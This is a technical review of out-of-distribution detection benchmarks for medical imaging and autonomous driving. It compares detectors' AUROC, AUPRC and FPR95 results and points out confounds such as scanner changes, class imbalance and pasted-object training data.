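The slides for two of the tumour types, human neuroendocrine tumour and human melanoma, share an institute, scanner and staining protocol with the ID slides, so only the tumour type differs. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector had AUROCs of 71.5 and 73.8 on these two. On each of the other five near-OOD groups, where equipment or staining also changed, its AUROC was 98.9 or more.

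Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the detector's strength comes from covariate shift. The detector reads early layers, where the effects of a new scanner or stain are most likely to show. When the equipment stays the same, the detector is of little practical use. To catch 95% of the neuroendocrine cells, it would also have to flag 84% of the ordinary ones. (The paper defines FPR95 the other way round, but its values for this benchmark are whole multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 ID test images.)

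The brain benchmark has no comparable check. Its stroke and tumour scans come from other research collections, so they differ in origin as well as disease. Gutbrod and colleagues matched the resolution and removed the skull from the images, but this does not remove every trace of the scanner. The same detector had an AUROC of 100 on scans from the held-back scanner, whose subjects have no unfamiliar disease. Its AUROC of 98.5 on strokes is therefore weak evidence that it responds to the lesion.

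A study across hospitals can separate the effect of an unfamiliar structure from that of a different scanner if it compares scans with and without the structure at the same site. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) has data that could support such a comparison. Its model is trained to synthesise medical images using scans from Oxford, then tested on scans from a second site with different scanners. The training scans contain no vascular stents, small tubes that hold a blood vessel open, so these serve as the unfamiliar structures. The study uses AUROC to measure how well the model's uncertainty identifies scans with stents. If the scans without stents came from Oxford and those with stents from the other site, a high AUROC could be due to the scanner.

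### More confident on unfamiliar instruments

The surgical benchmark shows why output-based detectors can do worse than guessing. When the classifier labelled a familiar image "Grasper", a tool for holding tissue, its mean probability was 79.07%. When it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments from pig kidney operations, which it was not trained on, the mean was 94.04%. A detector that treats high confidence as a sign of a familiar image would accept the robotic instruments more readily than real graspers. Output-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.7 on this dataset, and the energy score had 14.4.

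Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the robotic instruments were mostly close to those of the graspers. They suggest that the classifier tends to choose "Grasper" for any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class. The Mahalanobis distance still worked because the robotic instruments' features, although closest to the grasper class, were unusual for it. Its single-layer version had an AUROC of 94.8.

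On surgical images, ViM had an AUROC of 81.1 on near-OOD data but only 55.3 on far-OOD data, which should be easier to detect. Part of the reason may be the 1,000 images of bowel polyps in the far-OOD set. The classifier was very confident that these images contained no instrument, and it was nearly always right, since only ten of them do. The benchmark counts them as OOD because they come from another medical setting, even though one of the classifier's labels fits nearly all of them.

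On frames with medium smoke, maximum softmax probability and nearest neighbour both had AUROCs of 24, so they tended to score smoky frames as more normal than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often away from the instrument, in parts of the picture that the classifier makes little use of. This would explain an AUROC near 50, which is chance level, but not one of 24.

How the videos were split may explain the rest. All 427 clear test frames come from one operation that the classifier did not train on. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied clear frames for training. The patients and lighting in the smoky frames could therefore be more like those in the training frames than the patients and lighting in the clear test frames are. If so, the score partly measures how well the detector separates one operation from another.

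### Rejecting irrelevant images

Deep learning may be unnecessary for one simple kind of screening. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, compared two ways of separating ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and other types of retinal image. One method computed 39 hand-designed features, including how circular the bright region is and whether the corners are dark, and passed them to 100 decision trees. The other used ResNet-18, a small pretrained neural network.

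The trees and the network both had an AUROC of 1.000, and their accuracy on the external test images ranged from 98.5% to 100% depending on the resolution. At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183 on the same processor. Loading the model and the image took 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds, so a hospital system that keeps the model in memory would remove most of this difference.

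The perfect score doesn't show that either method would recognise a kind of image nobody had thought to include, because both were trained on tens of thousands of labelled images of the unwanted kinds. This makes the task ordinary two-class classification. The study also lists two datasets, one of skin photographs and one of bowel endoscopy, under both training and external testing, although it describes the external data as unseen. The score is still plausible, because the task is easy.

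### Newer detectors on unfamiliar diseases

Most newer work addresses the harder problem. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a detector should compare each new image directly with the training images. Hospitals usually can't do this, because the developer may not be allowed to share the training data.

One method trains a small network to separate a new image from all the training images. An unusual image is easier to separate, so the network needs fewer rounds of training than it does for an ordinary one. In each round, the hospital trains a copy of the network on the new image, and the developer trains another copy on the training images. They then average the two sets of parameters, with a weight of 0.2 for the hospital's and 0.8 for the developer's, and start the next round from the result. They exchange only parameters and a predicted class for the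 new image. In the best version, the developer uses only training images of that class.

The network could memorise the single image, which would make every image look easy to separate. Wagner and colleagues therefore crop, rotate or recolour that single image at random during training. This raised the AUROC by almost 14 points on skin photographs.

They tested the method on OpenMIBOOD's tumour slides but did not compare it with the all-layer Mahalanobis detector. The published figures allow a rough comparison:

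| Detector | Near-OOD average | Neuroendocrine tumour | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| DIsoN | 69.0 | 61.2 | 59.6 |
| PALM | 64.5 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

PALM changes how the classifier trains. The two studies used different networks and samples, but their near-OOD averages for maximum softmax probability and single-layer Mahalanobis agree to within one point, and their scores on individual tumour types agree to within two points. The older detector's lead over DIsoN shrinks from 23 points to between 10 and 14 when the equipment stays the same. The remaining lead suggests that it probably detects more than differences in equipment, though its tuning on examples of these tumours may account for some of the lead. DIsoN also needs between 40 seconds and four minutes per image.

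*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. At each noise level, the model estimates the direction that leads back towards plausible images. The detector adds noise in five steps, then computes a score from the estimated directions and how quickly they change between steps. It flags an image if its score would be unlikely for in-distribution data. Earlier diffusion detectors reconstructed the whole image, which took 940 milliseconds in the paper's comparison, while this method took 55.

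The near-OOD data were classes held back from the same dataset, often the diseased ones, which should reduce the role of scanner differences. Over six datasets, the average AUROC was 83.3 on near-OOD data and 93.7 on far-OOD data. Near-OOD scores ranged from 64.6 on kidney cells to 92.1 on bowel tissue. One model trained on colour tissue images was used for all the colour datasets, and another trained on kidney cells was used for the greyscale ones. On blood cells, the tissue model scored 89.6, slightly better than a model trained on blood cells (88.6). A model trained on ImageNet photographs scored 59.7, and one trained on all the colour medical datasets together scored 77.5.

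OOD detection is harder still for skin diseases. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Lai, Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on 40 skin conditions and used 158 others as OOD data. None of the eight earlier methods they compared had an AUROC above 72. The four that build on CLIP, an image-and-text model, did no better on average than the image-only methods. Lai and colleagues' own method creates stand-in outliers from the edges of lesions, because healthy background is too easy to tell from disease. On bowel tissue, its FPR95 was 37.6%, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method.

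In *DBMF*, Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026) treat every diseased image as OOD. Their classifier learns only normal endoscopy findings, and their detector combines a Mahalanobis score with a comparison between the image and short text descriptions of the normal classes. The detector's best AUROC was 94.6 on one dataset and 85.8 on a more varied one. On the more varied dataset, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted about 52% of OOD images, the lowest share among 12 methods.

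Their results also show that feature-based detectors are not always better in medicine. On the easier endoscopy dataset, with a ResNet-18, the output-based maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.3 and the feature-based Mahalanobis detector 84.1. With a vision transformer, Mahalanobis did better, at 94.5 against 87.1. Output-based detectors therefore don't always do as poorly on medical images as they did in OpenMIBOOD.

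### Does the model still work after the shift?

OpenMIBOOD includes labelled images from new scanners, but Gutbrod and colleagues report classification performance only on ID data. Their results show whether a detector flags images from a new scanner, but not whether the classifier still labels those images correctly. Other benchmarks test the classifier on such images directly.

The best-known benchmark is Camelyon17, the tumour-slide dataset in WILDS. Models train on small patches of lymph node tissue from three hospitals, and two other hospitals supply the validation and test data. In the original 2021 results, the standard model correctly classified 93.2% of patches from familiar hospitals and 70.3% from the test hospital. Later methods have passed 90% on the test hospital, partly by varying the stain colours during training. A model trained without such methods may therefore lose about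 23 points, but the loss with current methods is smaller.

MIDOG was a robustness test before it became part of OpenMIBOOD. The 2021 challenge required software to find dividing cells on slides from unfamiliar scanners, and the 2022 challenge added unfamiliar tumour types and animal species. The best entries had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 0.75 in 2021 and 0.76 in 2022. The challenge tested whether models could still recognise a dividing cell in a dog's tumour, whereas OpenMIBOOD tests whether detectors flag the same cell as OOD.

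MedMNIST-C, released in 2024, is a medical counterpart of ImageNet-C. It adds artificial damage to 12 collections of small medical images, with damage suited to each kind of image, such as stain deposits on tissue slides or lettering on skin photographs. As with ImageNet-C, the damage may not match the changes that occur in real hospital images.

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on shifts caused by CT settings. The task is to predict how long patients with head and neck cancer will survive or remain free of the disease. The benchmark has separate splits for pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current, made from the scans of 2,366 patients. In the slice-thickness split, for example, models train on scans with 2-millimetre slices, and the OOD test scans have 2.5-millimetre slices. Each test has 100 ID and 100 OOD patients.

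Zhao and colleagues trained 16 models, one for each combination of four settings and four outcomes. They measured the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk. The index generally fell on scans with unfamiliar settings, but only modestly for overall survival. Each test had only 100 patients, so small differences are uncertain, especially for the rarest outcome, which occurred in 134 of the 2,366 patients.

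Common detectors did not recognise these shifts. Averaged over the four settings, the energy score had an AUROC of 41 and ASH 42, so they tended to find the unfamiliar scans more normal. A survival model predicts risk over time and has no disease classes, which leaves output-based scores without their usual meaning. Zhao and colleagues propose a score based on the hazard $h(t_i)$, the predicted risk of the event in time interval $i$ for a patient who has not yet had it:

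$$S(x) = \sum_i \left(h(t_i) - \bar h(t_i)\right)$$

Here $\bar h(t_i)$ is the average hazard over the training patients. Because positive and negative differences cancel, the score measures high predicted risk more than unusual risk. If the average hazards in two intervals are both 0.1, a patient with hazards of 0.2 and 0 gets a score of zero despite a very different course. A seriously ill patient gets a high score even if the scan comes from a familiar scanner.

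### Segmentation, prevalence and clinical outcomes

Much medical software does segmentation, which means outlining a tumour or organ pixel by pixel. OpenMIBOOD covers only classification, which Gutbrod and colleagues name as a main limitation. They cite a 2023 study in which Vasiliuk and colleagues tested detectors for three-dimensional segmentation of lung nodules and brain tumours. A simple method based on the distribution of brightness in the image did about as well as methods that used deep features. This fits the results on tumour slides, since brightness can reveal a change of equipment without any information about disease.

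The proportions of familiar and unfamiliar images in these tests are also unrealistic, because most images in a hospital should be familiar. Cao and colleagues used equal numbers of each, as did Zhao and colleagues. In OpenMIBOOD, the average shifted or OOD dataset is 3 times as large as the ID test set for brains, 24 times for tumours and 59 times for surgery.

The imbalance does not affect AUROC, but it makes AUPRC nearly impossible to interpret. On the largest near-OOD set of surgical frames, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 61.7. Its AUPRC was 99.6 with OOD as the positive class and 1.0 with ID as the positive class. Both AUPRC figures mostly reflect how heavily OOD frames outnumber ID frames.

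The benchmarks also measure only how well a detector flags unusual images. They don't measure whether a radiologist or surgeon would have noticed the problem anyway, how long a false alarm takes to check, or whether any patient's diagnosis changed. A detector could have a high AUROC and still be useless if it mainly flags scans that staff already know come from a new machine. Measuring its benefit would require a study in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the flags.

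## How are driving systems tested?

Separate benchmarks test perception (recognising what is around the car), prediction (where other road users will go) and the whole system, which must also decide how to steer and brake. Perception methods have improved quickly, and the best now find most unknown obstacles in the standard test images while wrongly flagging very little of the ordinary road. Results for whole systems are less encouraging. In one simulator, a driving model hit obstacles even though it received their exact positions.

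### Unknown objects on the road

Most perception benchmarks in this field test semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of a camera image. The models usually train on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes labelled with 19 classes such as road, car and person. A crate that has fallen off a lorry belongs to none of these classes. The detector has to score each pixel rather than the whole image, because nearly everything around the crate is familiar.

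The main benchmarks differ in where the unknown objects come from and in how closely the surroundings resemble Cityscapes:

| Benchmark | Images | Unknown objects | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, NoKnown version | 1,043 | 1,709 real objects in seven categories | Same camera settings, lighting and region as Cityscapes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 388 real objects, from 31 different obstacles | Clear weather, snow and night |
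| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Animals, unusual vehicles and other large objects | Varied |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | 100 | Real objects | As in Lost and Found |
| Fishyscapes, Static part | 30 | Objects cut from other photographs and pasted in | Cityscapes images |

The Fishyscapes rows give the size of the validation sets, which many papers use for comparison, including *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026). The other rows give the number of test images.

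Unknown objects fill a tiny part of these scenes, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. In the evaluation by *ReinSeg* (2026) on STU, a benchmark that uses laser scans, only 87,499 of about 194 million measured points belong to anomalies. A detector that caught 95% of those points and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have an AUROC of at least 94. But it would raise 1.9 million false alarms for 83,000 correct ones, so 96% of the flagged points would be ordinary.

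Researchers rank methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, which many papers call average precision), with unknown pixels as the positive class. They also report FPR95, which here means the share of ordinary pixels flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones.

Both scores count pixels, so one large object can outweigh several small ones. Component-level scores count objects instead. An object counts as found if the flagged area overlaps it enough, and a flagged area with too little overlap counts as a false alarm. OoDIS, which *SAFe* (2026) uses alongside the older benchmarks, adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes.

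Benchmarks also differ in which pixels they count. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard scores exclude pixels outside the road and pavement, so a detector can flag trees and buildings without penalty. The study therefore also reports scores for Lost and Found on the full frame. The anomaly track is less restricted, since its objects can be anywhere in the scene. This matters for methods that first look for the road. The method in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) does well on both sets of road obstacles but less well on the anomaly track, where some objects are in vegetation or the sky.

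### Why the best obstacle detectors change places

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, collected published results for 25 methods on the obstacle track and 16 on Lost and Found. These are six of the 16 methods with results on both:

| Method | Outlier exposure | AUPRC, Lost and Found | AUPRC, obstacle track | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, obstacle track |
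|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 85.1 | 88.9 | 4.46 | 0.30 |
| DaCUP | No | 81.4 | 81.5 | 7.36 | 1.13 |
| UEM | Yes | 81.0 | 94.4 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| RbA | Yes | 79.3 | 95.1 | 22.57 | 0.08 |
| JSRNet | No | 74.2 | 28.1 | 6.59 | 28.86 |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 30.1 | 15.7 | 33.20 | 16.60 |

PixOOD, which scores how unusual a pixel is for its predicted class, ranks first on Lost and Found but seventh of 25 on the obstacle track. RbA, which flags regions that don't fit any known class, ranks first on the obstacle track but seventh of 16 on Lost and Found. When RbA is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, it also wrongly flags 0.08% of ordinary pixels on one benchmark and 22.57% on the other.

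The two rankings still have a rank correlation of 0.80 in AUPRC across the 16 shared methods, and the same nine methods take the first nine places on both benchmarks. Within those nine, the correlation is only 0.15. The benchmarks can therefore separate good methods from poor ones, but they cannot reliably identify the best of the good ones.

The change of surroundings explains some of the difference in results between the tracks. Snow and darkness are unlike anything in Cityscapes, and some detectors probably respond to them in addition to the obstacles. JSRNet reconstructs the road surface and flags whatever doesn't match, which may be why its AUPRC is so much lower on the obstacle track. But unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the results for RbA, which does better on the track where the surroundings are less familiar.

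Outlier exposure may also favour some methods on the obstacle track. In driving, it usually means cutting objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, pasting them into Cityscapes scenes, and training the network to treat the pasted pixels as unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) resizes and positions the objects at random. All of the first six methods on the obstacle track use outlier exposure, compared with two of the first six on Lost and Found. With outlier exposure, RbA's AUPRC on the obstacle track rises from 87.9 to 95.1, and its FPR95 falls from 3.33 to 0.08.

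However, outlier exposure can help on both benchmarks. Shoeb and colleagues tested it on one type of network, using the entropy of the class probabilities as the score. Training with pasted objects raised the AUPRC from 42.7 to 81.5 on the obstacle track and from 36.9 to 85.4 on Lost and Found. It is therefore unclear why RbA did poorly on Lost and Found. It may miss a few objects almost completely. FPR95 depends on the hardest 5% of unknown pixels, so a few missed objects can raise it greatly.

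The advantage of outlier exposure is harder to interpret on Fishyscapes Static because the test images, like the training images, contain pasted objects. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes out of their comparison for this reason. Results for PEBAL, which uses outlier exposure, show how misleading such a test can be. Its AUPRC is 92.1 on Static and 58.8 on Lost and Found in Yan and Elger's tables, but 5.0 on the obstacle track according to Shoeb and colleagues.

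### The best results of 2026

No method led all of these benchmarks in 2026. *LARAD* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 96.6 on the anomaly track, the highest in its comparison, with an FPR95 of 2.51. On the obstacle track, its FPR95 is only 0.07, but its AUPRC of 90.6 is below the 95.1 of RbA, a method from 2023. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, its AUPRC is 77.8, compared with 93.6 for PixOOD.

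A paper's claim to the best result depends on which methods it compares. Yan and Elger describe their AUPRC of 75.0 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes as the highest, but they did not compare their method with PixOOD. The result is still impressive for a method that needs no retraining and no examples of unknown objects. It takes a standard segmentation model, looks for gaps in the area labelled as road, and uses CLIP to check whether each gap contains a familiar object such as a car. The method it builds on had an AUPRC of 17.2 on the same images.

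These scores are far above those of early methods such as maximum softmax probability, which has an AUPRC of only 15.7 on the obstacle track. But that test has photographs of only 31 different obstacles, so a high score is limited evidence that a method will detect the many other things that can end up on a road.

### Bad weather and the BRAVO challenge

A perception model also has to label familiar objects correctly when conditions change. ACDC tests this with real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, using the same classes as Cityscapes.

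The BRAVO challenge combines this kind of test with the detection of unknown objects. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe its six subsets:

- real scenes from ACDC
- real scenes with unknown objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan
- 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 308 with artificial light flares
- 329 with the background replaced by a random one
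- 656 with artificial objects from 26 unknown classes.

Each entry gets two scores. The "semantic" score covers familiar objects. It combines the accuracy of the labels with five measures of whether the model's confidence matches its correctness. The OOD score combines AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95 for unknown objects, using the model's low confidence as the sign that a pixel is unknown. The organisers use the harmonic mean at every stage, including for the final index:

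$$\text{BRAVO} = \frac{2 \times \text{semantic} \times \text{OOD}}{\text{semantic} + \text{OOD}}$$

The winner had a semantic score of 69.8 and an OOD score of 88.1, and the harmonic mean of the two gives an index of 77.9. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its inputs, so an excellent score in one area can't make up for a very poor score in the other.

The two scores had a correlation of −0.05 across the submissions, so a team that made its model more reliable on familiar objects could not expect it to recognise unknown ones any better. The following results come from *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024). The first column is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures label accuracy by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by their combined area, then averaging over classes.

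| Model | mIoU | Semantic score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, linear output layer (winner) | 76.7 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 |
| DeiT III small, linear output layer | 44.9 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 67.4 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

The model with the Mask2Former decoder labels pixels most accurately and detects unknown objects best, but it has a lower semantic score than DeiT III, which labels pixels far less accurately. This is partly because the Mask2Former model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its labels are correct.

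But the score also penalises accuracy, because one of its six components is an AUPRC with wrongly labelled pixels as the positive class. An accurate model has fewer such pixels, which tends to lower this AUPRC, and the harmonic mean gives the lowest component the most influence. Kerssies and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggest the same cause. A semantic score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model copes with rain or fog.

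Pretraining made a large difference. The winning team added a single linear layer to DINOv2, an image model trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images, and then trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They also compared two small networks with the same type of output layer. The one pretrained with DINOv2 had an index of 69.9, while the one pretrained on ImageNet had 54.1. However, the DINOv2 training images may well have included objects that have no label in Cityscapes, so the test covers objects that are unlabelled in the driving data but not necessarily new to the model.

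Entrants in a second track could train on up to seven driving datasets instead of Cityscapes alone. The best index in that track was only 62.6, which surprised the organisers. This is weak evidence that extra driving data do not help, because the team that won the first track did not enter the second.

### Checking the whole image

A driving system could also check whether each camera image as a whole resembles its training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built such monitors from large pretrained image models. The pretrained model turns each Cityscapes training image into a list of features, and a second model learns how densely the training images are packed in each region of the feature space. The monitor flags a new image if it falls in a sparse region. This method requires no access to the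 perception model and no examples of unfamiliar images.

Their best combination used Grounding DINO, a pretrained object detector, with a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates densities. FPR95 here has the opposite meaning from the obstacle benchmarks, and is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones:

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted as familiar |
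|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 16% |
| Artificial objects from BRAVO | 2% |
| Snow from ACDC | 4% |
| Rain from ACDC | 35% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 0% |
| Streets in India | 0% |

The perfect score on the obstacle track has the same weakness as scores from medical benchmarks in which the scanner also changes. The images differ from Cityscapes in camera, place and weather, so the monitor may be responding to those differences instead of the obstacles. A fairer test would include obstacle-free images of the same roads. The result for Lost and Found is more informative because its conditions match those of Cityscapes, although it also lacks obstacle-free images for comparison.

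The ACDC result is better controlled. Keser and colleagues added clear-weather ACDC images to both the training data and the familiar test images, so the monitor could not separate familiar from unfamiliar images by the camera alone. Rain was the hardest condition. The monitor detected artificial drops on the lens almost perfectly, so a test using only artificial rain would have missed its weakness on real rain. It accepted about a third of the real rainy scenes, in which the rain affects the surroundings and not the lens.

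They also checked whether unfamiliar images cause more mistakes. They had three segmentation models, all trained on Cityscapes, label street scenes from India, and the monitor ranked the scenes by familiarity. For the model based on ResNet-50, the mIoU was 43.6 on all images, 44.7 on the most familiar three quarters and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. Familiarity is therefore related to accuracy, but rejecting the least familiar quarter of images raised the mIoU by only about one point, so a car that had to hand over control this often would benefit little.

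### Predicting what other road users will do

Prediction models forecast the paths of the vehicles and people around a car from their recent movements and, usually, a map. For these models, distribution shift involves changes in traffic and roads more than changes in how images look. Earlier studies each tested one kind of shift, such as unfamiliar road shapes, which made their results hard to compare.

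Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, instead split one dataset in several ways. They used about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A characterisation function $c$ describes each scenario $s$ by some property, and a splitting function $f$ assigns it to the SEEN or UNSEEN group:

$$s \;\xrightarrow{\;c\;}\; c(s) \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \{\text{SEEN}, \text{UNSEEN}\}$$

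Models train and are validated on SEEN scenarios only. The UNSEEN test scenarios, about 15% of the data, come from one end or an unusual part of the distribution. There are three such benchmarks:

- *BackgroundAgents* counts the road users that, according to human annotators, do not affect the car's behaviour. The scenarios with the most of them go into the test set, with these road users removed. A good model's predictions should hardly change when they disappear.
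- *EgoSafeShift* gives each scenario a safety score from the car's point of view. The test set contains the riskiest scenarios.
- *Environments* converts each road map into a graph and groups similar graphs. The test set contains the groups that stand out most clearly from the rest, which are mostly long, straight roads.

A fourth split, called Uniform, assigns scenarios at random and serves as a control. Average errors on this split changed by about 1% or less between the validation and test sets. Adding a new type of shift requires only a new pair of functions. All the benchmarks use the same recordings, so differences in sensors or data formats cannot affect the comparison.

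### Quality and stability

A bad model may lose little accuracy under shift because it had little to lose. Navarro and colleagues therefore compute two scores. Quality compares a model with a simple baseline, Naive, which predicts the car's path from its past movement alone, without a map or other road users. Stability compares the model with its own results on the Uniform split. Both start from the same ratio, calculated for each error measure $m$ on each group:

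$$\rho_{\text{group}} = \frac{m_{\text{group}}(\text{reference})}{m_{\text{group}}(\text{model})}$$

Since lower errors are better, a ratio above 1 means that the model beats the reference. The score for a benchmark combines the SEEN and UNSEEN ratios with a geometric mean, then averages over the measures:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{SEEN}} \cdot \rho_{\text{UNSEEN}}}$$

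On BackgroundAgents, models produce six candidate paths, and the final displacement error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of the six predicted ones. For example, the transformer model Wayformer has an error of 2.426 metres on SEEN scenarios and 2.944 on UNSEEN ones, compared with 11.364 and 12.758 for Naive. Naive's error is 4.68 times Wayformer's on SEEN scenarios and 4.33 times on UNSEEN ones, and the geometric mean of these ratios is 4.51.

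For stability, the reference is Wayformer's own error on the Uniform split, which is 2.306 metres on the validation set and 2.327 on the test set. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.79, with a geometric mean of 0.87. Repeating this for all five measures gives both scores:

| Error measure | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Final displacement, with a penalty for low confidence | 3.99 | 0.88 |
| Final displacement | 4.51 | 0.87 |
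| Average displacement along the path | 4.87 | 0.87 |
| Miss rate | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Collision rate | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Mean (the published score) | 3.10 | 0.92 |

The miss rate is the share of scenarios in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one. The collision rate is the share in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

Wayformer's predicted paths collide with other road users more often than those of a baseline that ignores other road users. This is the most worrying result, but the mean obscures it. Wayformer still scores high on quality because of the three displacement measures, which overlap heavily. The collision rate lowers its quality score but raises its stability score from 0.86 to 0.92.

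### Larger errors but fewer collisions

On BackgroundAgents, the final displacement error is 21% higher on average in UNSEEN scenarios than in SEEN ones, while the collision rate is 22% lower. The test scenarios have had their background road users removed, which probably leaves fewer paths to collide with, so the lower collision rate does not show that the models drive more safely in unfamiliar traffic.

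The rise in displacement error is partly misleading too. Naive receives no information about other road users, so removing them can't affect its predictions, yet its final displacement error still rises by 12%. The car's movements must therefore be harder to predict in the crowded scenarios that supply the test set. Since Wayformer's error rises by 21%, perhaps half of that increase is unrelated to the missing road users. Testing the same scenarios with and without the other road users would separate the two effects.

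EgoSafeShift shows the reverse pattern, with final displacement error rising by only 11% but the collision rate rising by 26%. Which of the two shifts is worse depends on whether distance from the true path or collisions matter more, and a single average doesn't show this.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, Wayformer has the highest quality score (2.80), but its stability is only 0.95. Naive has the highest stability (1.03), partly because it scores 1.19 on Environments. Its errors are smaller there than on the Uniform split, probably because the car's movements are easier to predict. A stability score above 1 may therefore reflect easier scenarios rather than a more robust model.

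Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark and attribute all differences to the shift, but some of the smaller differences could equally be due to the random seed. The framework is still a useful step towards a standard, because it makes the choice of shift explicit and lets others choose a different one. They have so far tried it only on driving data and name aviation as a possible next field.

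### Testing the whole driving system

An error in one component does not always cause an accident. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that perception tests should therefore be accompanied by measures such as collision rate and route completion.

Benchmarks of OOD detectors for driving systems often do not do this. In 2026, for example, researchers compared nine common detectors on simulated and real driving images. They created the unfamiliar images automatically by applying three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. They measured each detector's AUROC, AUPRC, F1 score at five thresholds, and running time.

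Detectors based on distance in feature space did best overall and were the most consistent, closely followed by density estimators. Results varied more for methods based on reconstruction or generative adversarial networks. The comparison covers more types of detector than earlier work on driving systems, which often tested only reconstruction methods. But all its shifts change only the appearance of familiar scenes, so the ranking may not hold for unknown objects. The scores also do not measure whether flagging an input would have prevented a crash.

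Closed-loop tests come closer to answering that question. The model controls a simulated car, and its steering and braking determine what the cameras record next. A small mistake can therefore grow into a collision, or the model can correct it in time.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built such a benchmark in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They argue that earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly tested models on the kinds of scenario they had trained on. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination, but one has a familiar scenario and the other a changed version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Any difference in performance should therefore come from the change.

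The changed routes cover 17 types of scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models and averaged the results over three random seeds:

| Driving model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
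| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned models lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate. The last row shows a rule-based program with full information from the simulator. The researchers extended this program to handle the new scenarios. Its high score shows that nearly all the routes can be completed, but comparing it with the learned models is unfair because the scenarios were new to them.

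Orion's performance dropped the least, but it still failed on more than half of the changed routes. TransFuser++ had about twice the relative drop but succeeded on more of those routes than any other learned model. The success rate on the changed routes is therefore the better first measure for choosing a model for unfamiliar roads, and the relative drop can be used to find where a model depends on familiar patterns.

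### Why cars hit obstacles they have detected

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four best learned models. They combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which also reflects traffic violations, and measured how much the combined score fell for each kind of change:

- When the right response was unusual, such as waiting behind a completely blocked road, the score fell by an average of 54%.
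- When the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, it fell by 34%.
- When it had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, it fell by 7%.
- When the change was irrelevant, such as a traffic cone in another lane, most models lost little.

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so errors in image recognition can't explain its failures. Its score on fully blocked roads still fell by 70%. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, the model's score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to steer around a familiar arrangement of cones rather than around whatever blocks the lane.

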